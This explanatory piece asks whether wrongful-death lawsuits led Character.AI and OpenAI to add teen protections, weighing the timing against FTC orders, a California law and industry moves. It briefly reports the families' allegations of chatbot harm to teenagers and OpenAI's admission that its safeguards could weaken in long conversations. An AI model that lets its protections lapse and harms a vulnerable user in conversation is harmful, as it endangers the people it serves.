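Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products soon after families sued them over teenagers' deaths. Within a day of Garcia's suit in October 2024, Character.AI announced changes to its model for minors, a reminder after an hour's use, and clearer notices that the characters were not real. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

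On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which was close to what the family alleged. It announced parental controls a week later and released them by the end of September.

These dates do not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. A company cannot build a safety feature in a day, so Character.AI must have started work before Garcia filed. OpenAI had announced break reminders and better detection of distress three weeks before the Raines sued. The suits more plausibly affected when the companies published their plans and how much they promised.

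Both companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including these two, to explain how their chatbots affect children. California's companion chatbot law followed in October. When Character.AI announced that month that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, its most costly change, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. A company being sued has a reason not to credit the lawsuit, so Character.AI's explanation doesn't settle whether the lawsuits prompted the change. But Meta, which these families had not sued, announced new parental controls for its AI characters the same month.

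The effect of a pending suit can also fade quickly. Seven weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns and would now relax the limits for most adults, since it had better tools for spotting distress.

A fair test would compare similar companies that differ only in whether they have been sued, but there are too few chatbot companies for that. A trial might provide better evidence, because a company's internal messages could show whether engineers or managers discussed legal risk when they chose a safeguard. Garcia, the case that had gone furthest, settled and so will not provide that evidence.
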